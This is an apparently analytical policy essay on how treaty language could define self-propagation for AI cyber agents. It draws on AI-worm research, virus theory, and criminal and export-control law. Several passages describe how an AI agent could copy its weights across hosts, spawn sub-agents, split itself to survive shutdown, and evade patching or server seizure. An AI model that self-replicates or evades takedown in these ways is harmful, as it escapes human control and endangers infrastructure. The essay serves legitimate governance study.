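# Defining self-propagation for AI cyber agents in treaty language

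## What a ban on self-propagating AI agents would have to tell apart

A computer worm is malware that spreads from one host (a computer or other device that runs software) to the next without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on computers over many steps. An agent that spread like a worm would break into a host, set up a copy of itself there, and go on from that host to others. A treaty against such agents would have to define self-propagation, which is hard because ordinary intrusions and ordinary AI products involve many of the same technical steps.

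In *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, published two days before the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, Fei (2026) urged them to agree limits on using adaptive worms against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. Fei's example of an older worm is NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread through the networks of multinational companies to at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia. Older worms use methods of attack that their developers fixed in advance, so they can stall where a network differs from what the developers expected. An adaptive worm uses a language model to work out a method for each host as it spreads. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one and ran it in an isolated test network.

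Fei argues that this weakens two familiar defenses. Patching the flaw the worm first used may not stop it, since it can find another, and neither may seizing the attacker's server, since the copies can run on the compromised machines. Fei thinks both governments have reason to care, because WannaCry, another 2017 worm, affected roughly 18,000 Chinese internet addresses and disrupted two large American hospital systems. A few weeks after Fei wrote, the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to self-replicate on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

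Dubber and Lazar (2025) approach the same technology from military policy in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They discuss fully autonomous agents that states build to plan and carry out cyber operations. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. But they matched existing AI tools to each of the seven stages into which the arms company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They judged the tools too weak only at the last stage, where the system must decide for itself what to do with its access, and regarded the rest as a problem of joining the parts together.

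They argue that losing control of such an agent would be worse than losing control of an armed robot, and they call "self-directed replication" the decisive difference. A robot runs out of fuel and ammunition, and a model on a single rack in a data centre is about as fragile because someone can unplug it. But once copies sit on networks around the world, defenders have to find every one. They also describe a version that splits the model across many hosts and keeps spare pieces on others, so that no host holds a complete copy. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would make this version hard to run, and guess that it lags current capability by a few years.

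Even so, Dubber and Lazar do not want a ban. Offensive cyber tools are cheap and easy to deny, they argue, and verification is difficult because a state that discloses a method of attack destroys its value. Code also leaks in a way that fissile material does not, as happened when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency. A ban would have no effect on the rogue states and criminals most willing to take risks, and it might make defenders complacent. Dubber and Lazar would rather keep the tools from spreading, invest in defence, and make sure people can still run power and water systems by hand.

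These objections are strongest against a ban on building such agents, where the evidence is inside a secret programme. They are somewhat weaker against a limit on use, which Fei asks for, because use leaves traces on the victims' machines. But either rule needs a definition, and so would the non-proliferation measures that Dubber and Lazar prefer, because someone has to say which tools those measures cover.

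### What governments have agreed so far

As of December 2026, a search of the reported outcomes of the year's US-Chinese talks found no definition of self-propagation. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) mentions no limit on worms among the results. The White House called the incidents "SI incidents", after President Trump's term "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". Neither passage, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), explains what counts as an incident.

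The talks in Shenzhen in November had a similar scope. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported beforehand that they would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Talks on autonomous weapons in general were even less advanced in September, when ministers and UN officials were still asking states to open negotiations (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

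A principle of human involvement does not settle whether a worm would be allowed, because a commander who orders the launch has plainly taken part in a decision, even if nobody chooses the hosts it reaches afterwards. A proposal in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has the same gap. In it, Brookings' Melanie Sisson would reserve to humans the authority to *initiate* AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The other contributor, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, addressed a broader problem by urging a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts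 propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### The parts of an intrusion and the parts of an agent

An intruder can break into a system with an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw in the system to gain control the owner never granted. A stolen password can give the intruder the same control without a flaw. The payload is whatever the intruder then puts on the host to do things such as encrypt files or keep a way back in.

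Intruders rarely get into the machine they want first, so they move from the first host to others in the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. Often a person directs this through a command server, which sends instructions to the malware on compromised hosts and collects the results. A worm can spread without those instructions because it carries everything it needs to find the next host, break in, and start a copy of itself there. Specialists count a worm's progress in generations. The copy on the first host it reaches from the launch point is generation one, the copy that one makes is generation two, and so on.

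An AI agent also has parts that can run on different machines. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A harness can be small and run almost anywhere, while the weights of a capable model fill a large file and need a powerful processor. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. A hosted model stays on a provider's machines and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Guan and colleagues chose an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor, so no provider could cut off the worm's access to the model.

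### Ten machines, reached four ways

Suppose a company has ten machines in one network. An intruder gets into machine 1 with a stolen password, and by the next morning all ten are compromised. The four versions that follow end with the same damage and differ only in how the other nine machines are compromised.

In the version with self-copying code, the intruder leaves a complete agent, including its harness and weights, on machine 1 and disconnects. Nobody outside the network does anything after that. The agent finds that machine 2 is reachable, breaks in, transfers a full copy of itself and starts it. The copy on machine 2 does the same to machine 3.

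An agent can also take over all ten machines without leaving the first. It breaks into each of the other nine in turn and starts a sub-agent there, a second agent that it assigns a task, such as searching that machine for contracts. Each sub-agent consists of a light harness and a page of instructions. It sends its queries to the model on machine 1 and never breaks into anything itself.

In directed lateral movement, the oldest method, a person at a command server looks at a map of the network and picks machine 2. The person instructs the malware on machine 1 to install a remote-control tool there, and it does. The person then looks at the map again and picks machine 3.

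In the last version the intruder leaves a small program with no weights on machine 1. The program sends a description of the network to a commercial provider's hosted model, receives a reply that names a machine and a method, carries it out, and puts a copy of itself on that machine. (Plenty of malware could call a hosted model without spreading at all; in this example it spreads.)

| How the ten machines fell | Who or what chose the next machine | What moved there | Where the reasoning ran |
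|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying code | The copy on the previous machine | The whole agent, with weights | On each compromised machine |
| Remote sub-agents | The parent agent on machine 1 | A light harness and a task | On machine 1 |
| Directed lateral movement | A person at the command server | A remote-control tool | Outside the network, with the operator |
| Malware calling a hosted model | The hosted model, through its reply | A small program without weights | On the provider's machines |

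As a rough working definition, software self-propagates if it, rather than an outside operator, carries out the step to the next host. Self-copying code meets this definition, and directed lateral movement does not. The other two rows are harder to classify. In one, the parent agent carries out all nine steps but stays where it was, and what it leaves on other hosts does not spread. In the other, the small program moves between hosts and carries out each step, but a model outside the network chooses where it goes, and that model belongs to a company with no part in the attack.

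Fei describes worms as malware that can "self-replicate and autonomously spread," and Dubber and Lazar use the phrase "self-directed replication." Both combine a condition about copying with a condition about control. A classic worm meets both conditions, so nobody had much reason to separate them, but the table includes cases that meet only one.

Real operations would not fit the table's categories neatly. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, machines with a graphics processor received the model, while weaker machines ran a copy of the agent that sent its queries to a model on another compromised machine. The worm copies itself, but on the weaker machines it works much like malware that calls a hosted model, except that the model runs on a compromised computer instead of a rented one. Dubber and Lazar imagine a military agent that combines even more methods, with a central planning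 module that gives tasks to specialised modules, controls its malware through a network of previously compromised machines, and may copy itself as well. They point out that existing malware tends to install its full payload only on hosts with resources to spare and a tiny loader elsewhere, so two machines in one outbreak can hold quite different code.

Two further variations are hard for almost any wording to handle. In the first, an AI agent replaces the person at the command server. The traffic reaching the ten machines could look the same as before, but no human has made a per-target decision, meaning a separate choice to compromise one particular host. In the second, the person chooses machines 2, 3 and 4 by hand and then switches the malware to run on its own, so three of the nine steps are directed and six are not. A treaty would then have to specify whether its definition applies to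 a program, a whole operation or a single step.

### What a definition has to do

Drafters have to agree on what they fear before they can write a definition that sorts these cases as they intend. If they fear an outbreak that nobody can stop, the ban might reasonably exclude the hosted-model version, because the provider can end it by closing an account. If they fear that one person can attack thousands of machines without choosing each of them, the ban should cover that version. Fei's article contains both worries, and both are valid, but they lead to different definitions.

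A ban also has to exclude lawful work. A software company might let an agent start sub-agents on nine rented machines to run tests overnight. This case would match the table's row for remote sub-agents exactly. The only difference is that the company had permission to use the machines, so a definition based only on technical steps would cover it.

The other requirement is that an investigator can establish a breach afterwards from whatever evidence remains. For a drafter worried about scale, the wording "an AI system that spreads to new hosts without a human decision on each one" sorts the four versions fairly well, because it excludes directed lateral movement and covers the other three. But an investigator would have to prove that nobody approved the step to machine 7. Any record of an approval would be at the operator's end, quite possibly in the hands of the accused government, which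 could simply claim that an officer had given approval nine times.

A narrower wording would be "software that places a copy of its own model weights on another host". Investigators could look for the weights file on machine 2 and try to trace the transfer from machine 1, with much less need to know what anyone intended. However, this wording covers only one of the four versions, self-copying code, and a developer could avoid it by keeping the weights on machine 1 and sending only the harness to the other nine machines.

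## Formal definitions of self-copying programs and what cannot be decided about them

Both of those wordings leave open what counts as a copy, and where the copying software ends and its surroundings begin. Computer scientists have worked on these questions since 1983, when Fred Cohen wrote an experimental program that spread through a shared computer. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as software that infects other programs by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself".

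This definition covers programs whether or not they cause harm or have the user's permission. Cohen's example of a useful virus is a program that asks the user's permission, compresses a file to save disk space, and attaches itself to that file. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run, also counts as a virus when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. Cohen excluded worms, such as an early one at Xerox, because they moved through networks without attaching themselves to other programs. A treaty on worms therefore could not use this wording, but Cohen's mathematical version does cover worms because it does not require attachment.

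### Viral sets

Cohen also described a virus more loosely, as a sequence of symbols that, when a machine interprets it, "causes other sequences of symbols to contain (possibly evolved) virus(es)" (quoted in van Zelst, 2008, *Turing machines and computer viruses*). This description is circular, because deciding whether a program is a virus requires knowing whether its product is one. Cohen avoided this by defining whole families of programs at once.

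The mathematical definition uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Programs and data both sit on the tape. Let *M* be such a machine and *V* a set of programs. The pair (*M*, *V*) is a viral set if it meets this condition:

> For every *v* in *V*, whenever *M* runs *v*, *M* later writes some *v′*, also in *V*, on a different part of the tape.

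Spinellis states the condition in full notation, with a time for each event. *M* must write at least part of the copy after it starts to run *v*, so a copy already on the tape does not count.

The simplest viral set *V* contains one program that writes exact copies of itself. *V* could also contain two programs, *a* and *b*, where *a* writes only *b* and *b* writes only *a*. Both are viruses, although neither copies itself directly. *V* can even be infinite, as with a virus Cohen described that inserts random statements into each new copy. The definition does not limit how much *v* and *v′* may differ, so a worm could belong to a viral set even if a language model rewrote all of its code at every step.

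The condition is much stricter about what the descendants do, because every member of *V* has to write another member. In the ten-machine example, the parent agent on machine 1 starts nine remote sub-agents, but they start nothing, so they belong to no viral set. Neither does the parent, unless it also copies itself. The condition would therefore exclude the software company's overnight tests.

The same strictness leaves a large gap. Suppose a worm counts its generations and stops at the fiftieth. The fiftieth copy writes nothing, so it is not in *V*. The forty-ninth writes only the fiftieth, so it is not in *V* either, and the same reasoning excludes every earlier copy back to the first launch. The whole outbreak falls outside the definition, however many hosts it reached. A treaty could avoid this by requiring a small number of observed steps instead of an endless chain, for instance a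 copy that went on to make one more copy.

### The same code on different machines

Whether a set of programs is viral depends on the machine that runs it. Spinellis lists Cohen's proofs that every finite sequence of symbols is a virus on some machine, that on some machines every sequence is a virus, and that on others none is. For example, any sequence is a virus on a machine that duplicates whatever is on its tape, while a machine that never writes anything cannot run a virus.

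An agent that carries its own weights might spread among machines with powerful processors and do nothing on the rest. A small program that calls a hosted model stops spreading when the provider closes the account, even though its code has not changed. A phrase such as "software capable of self-propagation" is therefore incomplete until the drafters specify an environment, perhaps computers and networks in ordinary use. Specifying the environment is easier after an incident, because it is the victim's network as it was that day.

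Cohen's condition also requires the program to produce a copy on every run. A worm that sometimes finds no vulnerable neighbour would meet this condition only if the analyst treated a vulnerable neighbour as part of *M*.

### Cohen's undecidability argument

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. The argument assumes that the procedure exists and derives a contradiction:

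1. Suppose there is a procedure *D* that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and always correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. *D* is itself a program, so another program can contain it. Write a program *C* that runs *D* on the text of *C*.
3. Write *C* so that it infects another program if *D* returns "not a virus", and infects nothing if *D* returns "virus".
4. If *D* returns "virus", then *C* infects nothing, and *D* was wrong.
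5. If *D* returns "not a virus", then *C* infects another program, and *D* was wrong again.

Since *D* is wrong about *C* either way, it cannot exist.

The second step assumes that a program can obtain its own text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees this, and *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* (Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion, 2006) bases its theory of viruses on that theorem. For any computable function *g*, there is a program *e* that returns *g*(*e*, *x*) when it runs on input *x*. In other words, *e* behaves as if it had received its own text as an extra input. Every general-purpose programming language therefore contains programs that output their own text, so language designers could not remove self-copying without severely limiting what the language can do.

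Cohen used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether two descendants of a virus are equivalent. In his example, two descendants are identical except for one line, and each runs a supposed equivalence test on the pair. If the test returns "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they behave differently. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave the same. The test is wrong in both cases. This result would apply to a treaty that defined a copy as "functionally equivalent software".

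Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing machines, but this does not make the problem easy. Spinellis studied the narrower task of deciding whether a program descends from one known virus of limited length. The virus in Spinellis's proof carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag. Each generation tries one combination of true and false values for the formula's variables and sets the flag if the formula is true. Trying every combination takes four generations for a formula with two variables and more than a quadrillion for one with fifty.

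A detector that could quickly determine whether a copy with the flag set would ever appear could also determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. That problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. So even when investigators have the original program, determining from the code alone whether another program descends from it can be impractically slow.

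### Adleman's version

Leonard Adleman, who came up with the name "virus" for Cohen's program, took a more abstract approach. Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, treated a virus as a function *A* that turns any program *p* into an infected program *A*(*p*). In the restatement by Bonfante and colleagues, a computer holds a fixed number of programs *r* and data files *d*. Write *p*(*r*, *d*) for the result of running *p* there. In every such situation, the infected program does one of three things:

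- It injures, which means it does the same thing whatever program it infected: *A*(*p*)(*r*, *d*) = *A*(*q*)(*r*, *d*) for all *p* and *q*.
- It infects. If *p*(*r*, *d*) = (*r′*, *d′*), the infected program produces the same result, except that it may replace any program in *r′* with its infected form.
- It imitates the original program: *A*(*p*)(*r*, *d*) = *p*(*r*, *d*).

This definition has two advantages for a treaty drafter. It separates spreading from doing damage, so a treaty could prohibit one without requiring proof of the other. It also identifies the virus with the transformation *A*, so two infected programs can carry the same virus without looking alike.

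However, Adleman's definition assumes a fixed number of programs, so no new program can appear on the computer. This excludes what Adleman called an organism, a program that adds a copy of itself and leaves the other programs alone. Most worms are closer to organisms than to viruses in this sense, so a treaty that adopted Adleman's conditions would miss many of the programs it was meant to cover. Bonfante and colleagues offer a broader definition that includes organisms, but they concede that it also covers programs that hardly anyone would call viruses.

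### What the proofs leave possible

Cohen's argument shows that no procedure can classify every possible program in advance and always finish with a correct answer. Much more is possible if any one of these requirements is dropped. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. The example virus in Cohen's paper marks infected files with the line 1234567, so a scanner could refuse to run any file that starts with that line. An attacker could defeat this scheme just as easily by changing the marker to 123456.

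Spinellis likewise notes that a scanner could flag every program with the same copying function as the NP-complete virus, regardless of the program's counter and flag. The scanner would run quickly, and most computer users would tolerate its few false alarms. Evans (2017) sums up the position in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". False alarms would matter more in a treaty dispute. A scanner match might be a reason to open an investigation, but it would be weak grounds for accusing a government.

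An investigator with a record of an actual run has an easier task than *D*, because the record contains the behaviour that *D* had to predict. The investigator compares what ran on machine 1 with what later appeared on machine 2, and checks whether the software on machine 1 put it there. If the treaty defines a workable test of sameness, this comparison takes a finite number of steps. This assumes that the evidence survives, which is a separate forensic problem.

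Cohen also argued that observing a program's behaviour cannot settle, in general, whether it copies itself. His example was a compiler, which reproduces itself only when given particular inputs. This argument concerns inputs the program has not yet received, so it does not cast doubt on a copy that investigators have already seen. A single run can prove that a program copies itself, but a month without copying cannot prove that it never will. Inspectors could therefore establish that a tool breached the treaty even where they could never have certified it as safe.

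### Who supplies the description and the copying mechanism

None of this settles what "self" means. Webster and Malcolm's *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* gives the most useful treatment of that question. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's account, in which reproduction needs a description of the thing to be reproduced and a mechanism that builds a copy from that description. The paper classifies reproducers by where the description and the mechanism come from.

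| Type | Source of the self-description | Source of the copying mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The reproducer | The reproducer | Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton |
| II | The reproducer | An outside agent, at least in part | A biological virus that infects bacteria |
| III | An outside agent, at least in part | The reproducer | A compiler given its own source code |
| IV | An outside agent, at least in part | An outside agent, at least in part | A photocopied page |

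They then apply the scheme to a small computer virus that reads its own file and adds the contents to the start of another program. The same code can be classified in two ways, depending on how the analyst treats the operating system. If the analyst takes the operating system for granted, like a law of nature, the virus is Type III, because it does its own copying but needs the file store to find its own file. If the analyst counts the operating system as an outside agent, the virus is Type IV, like the photocopied page.

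Webster and Malcolm accept this openly in a follow-up paper, *Formal Affordance-based Models of Computer Virus Reproduction*. They classify the analyst's model of the virus, rather than the virus itself, as "assisted" or "unassisted". Their list of possible outside agents includes services on other computers and even the user. This flexibility suits antivirus engineers, who can fit the model to whatever their monitoring software can observe. In a treaty it would be a serious defect, because each government could choose the model that cleared its own operation.

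### The four patterns again

The self-copying agent in the ten-machine example carries its own files and tools for moving them. It is Type I if the operating system and the network count as background, and another type if they do not.

With remote sub-agents, the parent on machine 1 never reproduces, so the scheme does not apply to it. The sub-agent software appears on nine machines but contributes nothing to its own copying, so it is Type IV. This agrees with the result from viral sets.

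The scheme does not clearly classify directed lateral movement. Suppose the remote-control tool copies its own file to the next machine when the operator tells it to. If the operator's choice of machine is part of the copying mechanism, the tool is Type II. If not, it is Type I, the same as the worm. Webster and Malcolm have no separate category for choosing the target, yet that choice is the main difference between an operator's intrusion and a worm. Cohen's first experiments raise the same problem, because the software was a virus by Cohen's definition, but Cohen manually triggered each step of every infection as a precaution.

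Malware that calls a hosted model is the hardest case to classify. If "self" includes the model, the software on machine 2 is not a complete copy, because the weights never left the provider's machines. If "self" means only the small program, machine 2 does hold a complete copy, but the program relied on the model to choose the target and the method. That makes it Type II, like the virus that relies on a bacterium's machinery. A defendant could use the first reading to deny that a copy was made, or the second to deny that the program copied itself. If the model also wrote new code for each host, part of the description would come from outside too, and the malware would drop to Type IV even though it had become more adaptable.

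In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the agent on weaker machines relied on a model running on another compromised host. That model counts as outside help if an analyst looks at one weak machine alone, but not if the analyst treats all the compromised machines as one system.

Webster and Malcolm conjecture that any reproducer that needs help must at some point combine with its helper to form a Type I reproducer, which has everything it needs to reproduce. For example, a page and a photocopier together count as Type I. If lawyers can choose where to draw the boundary around a system, they can classify any copying process as self-copying.

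### Fixing the boundary and the tolerance

Drafters could define "self" by listing the kinds of outside help a program can use and still count as self-propagating. The list might include the operating system, ordinary network services, the victim's own software, and a model hosted elsewhere. Including the hosted model would extend the ban to malware that calls one, but drafters who mainly fear an unstoppable outbreak could leave it out. The list would exclude a person who selects each target machine, so directed lateral movement would stay outside the ban.

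The artificial-life researcher Christopher Langton, whom Webster and Malcolm quote, preferred a general standard under which responsibility for the offspring lies "primarily", but not totally, with the parent. Courts are used to words like that, but "primarily" would invite an argument about percentages in cases where a language model did the planning and a small program did the rest. A list seems to me the better drafting technique, though it would need revision as the technology changed.

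A treaty that uses the word "copy" needs to state how much a program can change and still count as one. An exact match between files is easy to check, but it fails if a single character differs, and storing a model's weights at lower precision changes nearly all the numbers while leaving the model's behaviour much the same. Cohen's viral sets, by contrast, permit any amount of change. A workable rule might treat new software as a copy if the earlier software put it on its host and it then carried out the same kind of step to another host. That would cover a worm that rewrites itself and exclude sub-agents that never spread. It would also miss an outbreak that defenders stopped after one step, so a treaty might include a file comparison as an alternative test.

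### Does undecidability defeat a legal definition?

A law against self-copying programs can have definite content even if no procedure can identify all such programs. Otherwise, almost every law about what software does would fail for the same reason. *Computer Virus Infections*, an article from the US National Security Agency, connects the problem to Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Whether a program will ever output a forged invoice is also undecidable, but nobody concludes that computer fraud has no definition.

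Unlike *D*, a court also judges one program on one network, can hear evidence about what happened, and can decline to find a breach when the evidence is too weak. Cohen's program *C* defeats *D* by obtaining *D*'s verdict and then doing the opposite, which a program cannot do when a court rules on its past behaviour. An American jury convicted the author of the 1988 internet worm without any general test for worms, and criminal codes define many offences that no algorithm could detect in advance.

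The objection is much stronger against a treaty that required inspectors to approve every AI agent before release. Inspectors would have to let some dangerous agents through, reject some harmless ones, or leave some cases undecided. The objection also counts against wording based on what software is capable of doing. Cohen observed that most compilers have the capability of a virus, so every use of a compiler is a potential attack. An AI agent that can run commands and move files is similar, and a ban on agents "capable of copying themselves" could cover a large share of the ordinary coding agents that companies now use.

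## Definitions in criminal law, export controls and calls for AI red lines

Lawmakers have defined self-copying software for more than thirty years. Most of their definitions make copying optional and rely on a harmful purpose or the lack of an owner's permission, so courts applying them rarely have to decide what counts as a copy. China's definition requires copying, as do more recent proposals on AI replication. Export controls cover the tools that produce and direct malicious software, but not the software itself.

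### Copying as an example and as a requirement

In California it is a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into any computer or network. *Section 502* of the California Penal Code (2024) defines a contaminant as instructions designed to alter, destroy, record or send information without the owner's permission. It mentions "self-replicating or self-propagating" viruses and worms only as examples, and defines neither term. The "or" suggests that the terms differ, but a court does not need to decide how, because a program that neither replicates nor propagates itself can still be a contaminant.

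All four versions of the ten-machine break-in would qualify. Directed lateral movement is included because the operator's remote-control tool also sends out information without permission. The software company's overnight tests would not qualify, because the information on the rented machines belongs to the company.

Section 502 also treats anyone who causes access to a computer "by any means" from another jurisdiction as having accessed it personally. A treaty could similarly hold whoever launches a worm responsible for every host it reaches, so that a government could not blame the later steps on the software.

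China's definition is much narrower. The State Council's *Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (1994) defines a computer virus as code that meets all three of these conditions: it damages a computer's functions or data, affects the computer's use, and can copy itself. Shanxi Province repeated these conditions in its own rules. The national regulations remain in force in an amended version, the State Council's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Computer Information System of China* (2011).

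Under this definition the remote sub-agents are not viruses, and neither is the operator's tool unless it can copy itself. Even the self-copying agent might not count as a virus if it only read documents and damaged nothing. "Can copy itself" is also a test of capability, so whether a program meets it depends on the machine, as Cohen proved for viral sets. These gaps matter little inside China, because prosecutors who cannot prove copying can use a vaguer category. The 1994 fines for deliberately introducing a virus, up to 5,000 yuan for an individual and 15,000 for an organisation, also apply to "other data endangering computer information system security".

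India's Information Technology Act defines "virus" without requiring copying. Under section 43, as Income Tax India reproduces it in *Penalties, Compensation and Adjudication*, a virus is anything that damages a computer resource or degrades its performance. So is a program that "attaches itself to another computer resource" and runs when some event occurs. Cohen originally required attachment, but under the Act it is only an alternative to damage. Anyone who introduces a virus without permission from the computer's owner or the person in charge of it owes the victim compensation.

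### A convention that avoids the word "worm"

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to criminalize certain acts in their own law. It has 80 parties, according to EU Monitor. Its drafters deliberately avoided the terms "worm" and "virus". The committee of the parties explains in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019) that fashions in malware change, so a treaty that used such terms would soon be obsolete. The committee therefore looks at the purpose and effects of malware.

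Article 6 of the convention applies to people who make, sell or possess a device "designed or adapted primarily" to commit offences such as illegal access or interference with data. The committee thinks malware will normally meet this test. A general coding agent that an intruder downloads and uses unchanged probably would not, although the break-in would still be illegal access. It is less clear whether an intruder "adapts" an agent by giving it a page of instructions, because the instructions can direct the agent to break into systems without any change to its code, whereas adapting ordinary malware means changing its code.

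The committee takes the same approach to botnets, which are networks of compromised computers that another computer controls. It considers whether someone uses the computers without consent and for crime, and treats the links between them as irrelevant. People applying the convention therefore do not have to distinguish a worm from movement that an operator directs.

In 2006 the convention's committee agreed that smartphones were "computer systems", so the parties did not have to amend the treaty to cover them. A treaty on self-propagation could use a similar committee to keep a list of permitted outside help up to date. The convention's explanatory report defines "automatic" as "without direct human intervention", and in that sense every running program acts automatically. Even the remote-control tool in directed lateral movement carries out thousands of instructions after the operator's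 one command. A ban on spreading "without human intervention" would therefore have to specify which intervention it meant.

EU Monitor describes the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, as aligned and compatible with the Budapest Convention. The UN convention's definition of electronic data includes programs, according to the SIRIUS Project's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, so an agent's weights and its harness would both count as data. In California, by contrast, a contaminant has to be a set of "computer instructions", so a defendant could argue that a file of weights contains only numbers. That argument would rarely succeed when the weights come with a harness, but a treaty could prevent it by listing weights.

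### How the Wassenaar Arrangement defined "intrusion software"

The most detailed definition of hacking tools that a large group of states has agreed on is in the export-control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member countries, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. The Arrangement cannot bind its members, who apply the list through their own laws (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). In the European Union the list is directly applicable law, according to the Swedish arms and conflict research institute SIPRI (2026).

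During the Arab Spring it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by negotiating an entry on "intrusion software", which the members adopted in 2013. The definition, which the US government printed in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), combines a condition on design with a condition on function:

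- **Design:** Someone "specially designed" or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. These are techniques for the safe execution of code, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area.
- **Function:** The software extracts data, changes system or user data, or alters "the standard execution path of a program or process" to run instructions from outside.

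The definition excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that protects copyright, and programs that owners install to track their equipment.

This definition does not depend on whether a program spreads. A worm would usually qualify because most worms evade defences, but the agent in the ten-machine example might not. If it logged in to each machine with stolen passwords and made no effort to hide, it arguably would not defeat a "protective countermeasure" as the negotiators technically defined the term.

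#### Controlling the tools instead of the software

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software but decided not to control it. In 2013 they instead controlled systems and software specially designed for its "generation, operation or delivery", or for communicating with it, and the technology needed to develop it. John King, a British export-control official, gave the reasons in slides that the group published as *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, so a list could not describe them all. Controlling it could also have made every infected device an export violation. For example, a traveller who flew abroad with an infected laptop would have unknowingly exported a controlled item.

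A treaty on self-propagation would face the same problem on a larger scale. When machine 1 infects machine 2 across a border, the software comes from a victim's computer. If the treaty prohibited the transfer of a copy without specifying who was responsible, the victim or the victim's government might be in breach. The prohibition therefore has to apply to the launch or to the person responsible for it.

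The Wassenaar solution also assumes that the tools stay with the operator and only the intrusion software they produce goes to the target. A commercial surveillance kit works this way, with its control panel in a police station and its implant on a suspect's phone. An adaptive worm does not, because the agent it copies to each victim's machine is itself a system for generating and delivering intrusion software. If that agent were specially designed for this purpose, every copy would be a controlled item, which is the result the negotiators were trying to avoid.

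By contrast, the controls leave a gap for open-weight models. A general model that can write exploits is not specially designed to do so. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software "in the public domain", which anyone may pass on without restriction, and many open-weight models would meet that description. King's slides list open-source penetration-testing tools, which security specialists use to attack a system with its owner's consent, among the items that members do not control.

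#### The objection from defenders

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the 2013 entry. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products with zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products and treated private vulnerability research as "technology" for developing intrusion software.

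The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters thought the wording failed to describe the items the negotiators had in mind and would burden honest businesses with licences. Many also warned that the technology control could cripple security research. Hinck explains that researchers show a flaw is real by writing a small working exploit, and that sending one abroad, or even showing it to a foreign national, could have required a licence. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected to the definition itself, because their own products also hook into a system and modify its code.

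Defenders of the 2013 text thought these fears exaggerated. The digital-rights group Access Now judged the controls narrowly tailored to products used only for surveillance. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb trade in systems for spreading intrusion software, not to restrict the malware samples or exploits that researchers use. But licensing officers have to apply the control list as written, and the control on technology covered research regardless of what the drafters had intended.

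#### What the members changed

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. They agreed on four main changes:

1. The phrase "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with" in the entries for systems and software. Security software that merely exchanges data with malware was no longer covered for that reason alone.
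2. The software entry no longer covers products limited to providing basic updates and upgrades.
3. The technology controls no longer apply to the disclosure of vulnerabilities or to the response to cyber incidents.
4. A note preserves each government's right to check that people who rely on the disclosure and response exemptions are complying with the controls.

The "command and control" wording probably dates from 2016, although Hinck and the Federal Register date all of the changes they describe to December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting lists amendments to both entries, and King's slides from July 2017 already include the phrase. The exemptions date from December 2017, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's second *Summary of Changes* (2017).

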